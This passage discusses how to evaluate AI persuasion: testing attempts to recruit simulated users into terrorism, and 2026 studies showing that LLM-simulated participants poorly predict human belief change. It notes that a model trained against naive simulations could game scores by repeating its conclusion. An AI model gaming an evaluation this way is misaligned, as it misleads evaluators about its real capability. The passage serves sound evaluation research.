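Some topics are unsuitable for human trials, however good the debrief. No ethics committee should allow an AI system to try its hardest to recruit volunteers into a terrorist group. Here, testers can measure how often the system tries to persuade a simulated user, as Kowal and colleagues did. They argue that attempts matter in their own right, because even a low success rate could cause serious harm. Testers could estimate how persuasive the arguments are from human trials on ordinary topics, though nobody knows how well persuasive ability carries over from tax policy to terrorism.

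### Could simulated people replace participants?

Language models that play the person being persuaded are cheap and can't be harmed by a conspiracy theory in the way a person can. But the evidence so far suggests they're poor substitutes for people for measuring persuasion.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, 2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. Six language models then simulated each participant. When the models were given participants' real starting views, five of the six showed no significant bias in the average final view. Their typical error for an individual was still 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point agreement scale. All six models failed when they weren't given the real starting views.

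The simulated participants also changed their minds more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They couldn't predict which comments people would find convincing, which is a serious flaw in a test that compares persuaders. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also found that models and people agreed only slightly about what was persuasive, with scores of 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People responded more to new content and assertive language, and models responded more to formatting.

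Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, show how this can distort a ranking. They had five leading models try to persuade simulated people, along with a trivial program that just repeated that the claim was true or false. Against an ordinary simulated person, the program came second out of six.

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated person that keeps track of several related beliefs and updates them by fixed rules. The trivial program came last against this simulation. An AI judge scored the new simulation's behaviour 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 65 for the ordinary simulation. But when both simulations were compared with real people who had started from similar beliefs, the new one was only slightly more accurate. It may be a better test subject, but the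 evidence is thin.

Simulated people could still help with the early stages of elicitation. Testers might use them to narrow fifty prompts to five, then try those five on real participants, along with a few of the rejected prompts to check that the screening worked. The final scores should come from people, because a model trained only against an ordinary simulation could learn to keep repeating its conclusion, which would raise its score without making it better at persuading a person.
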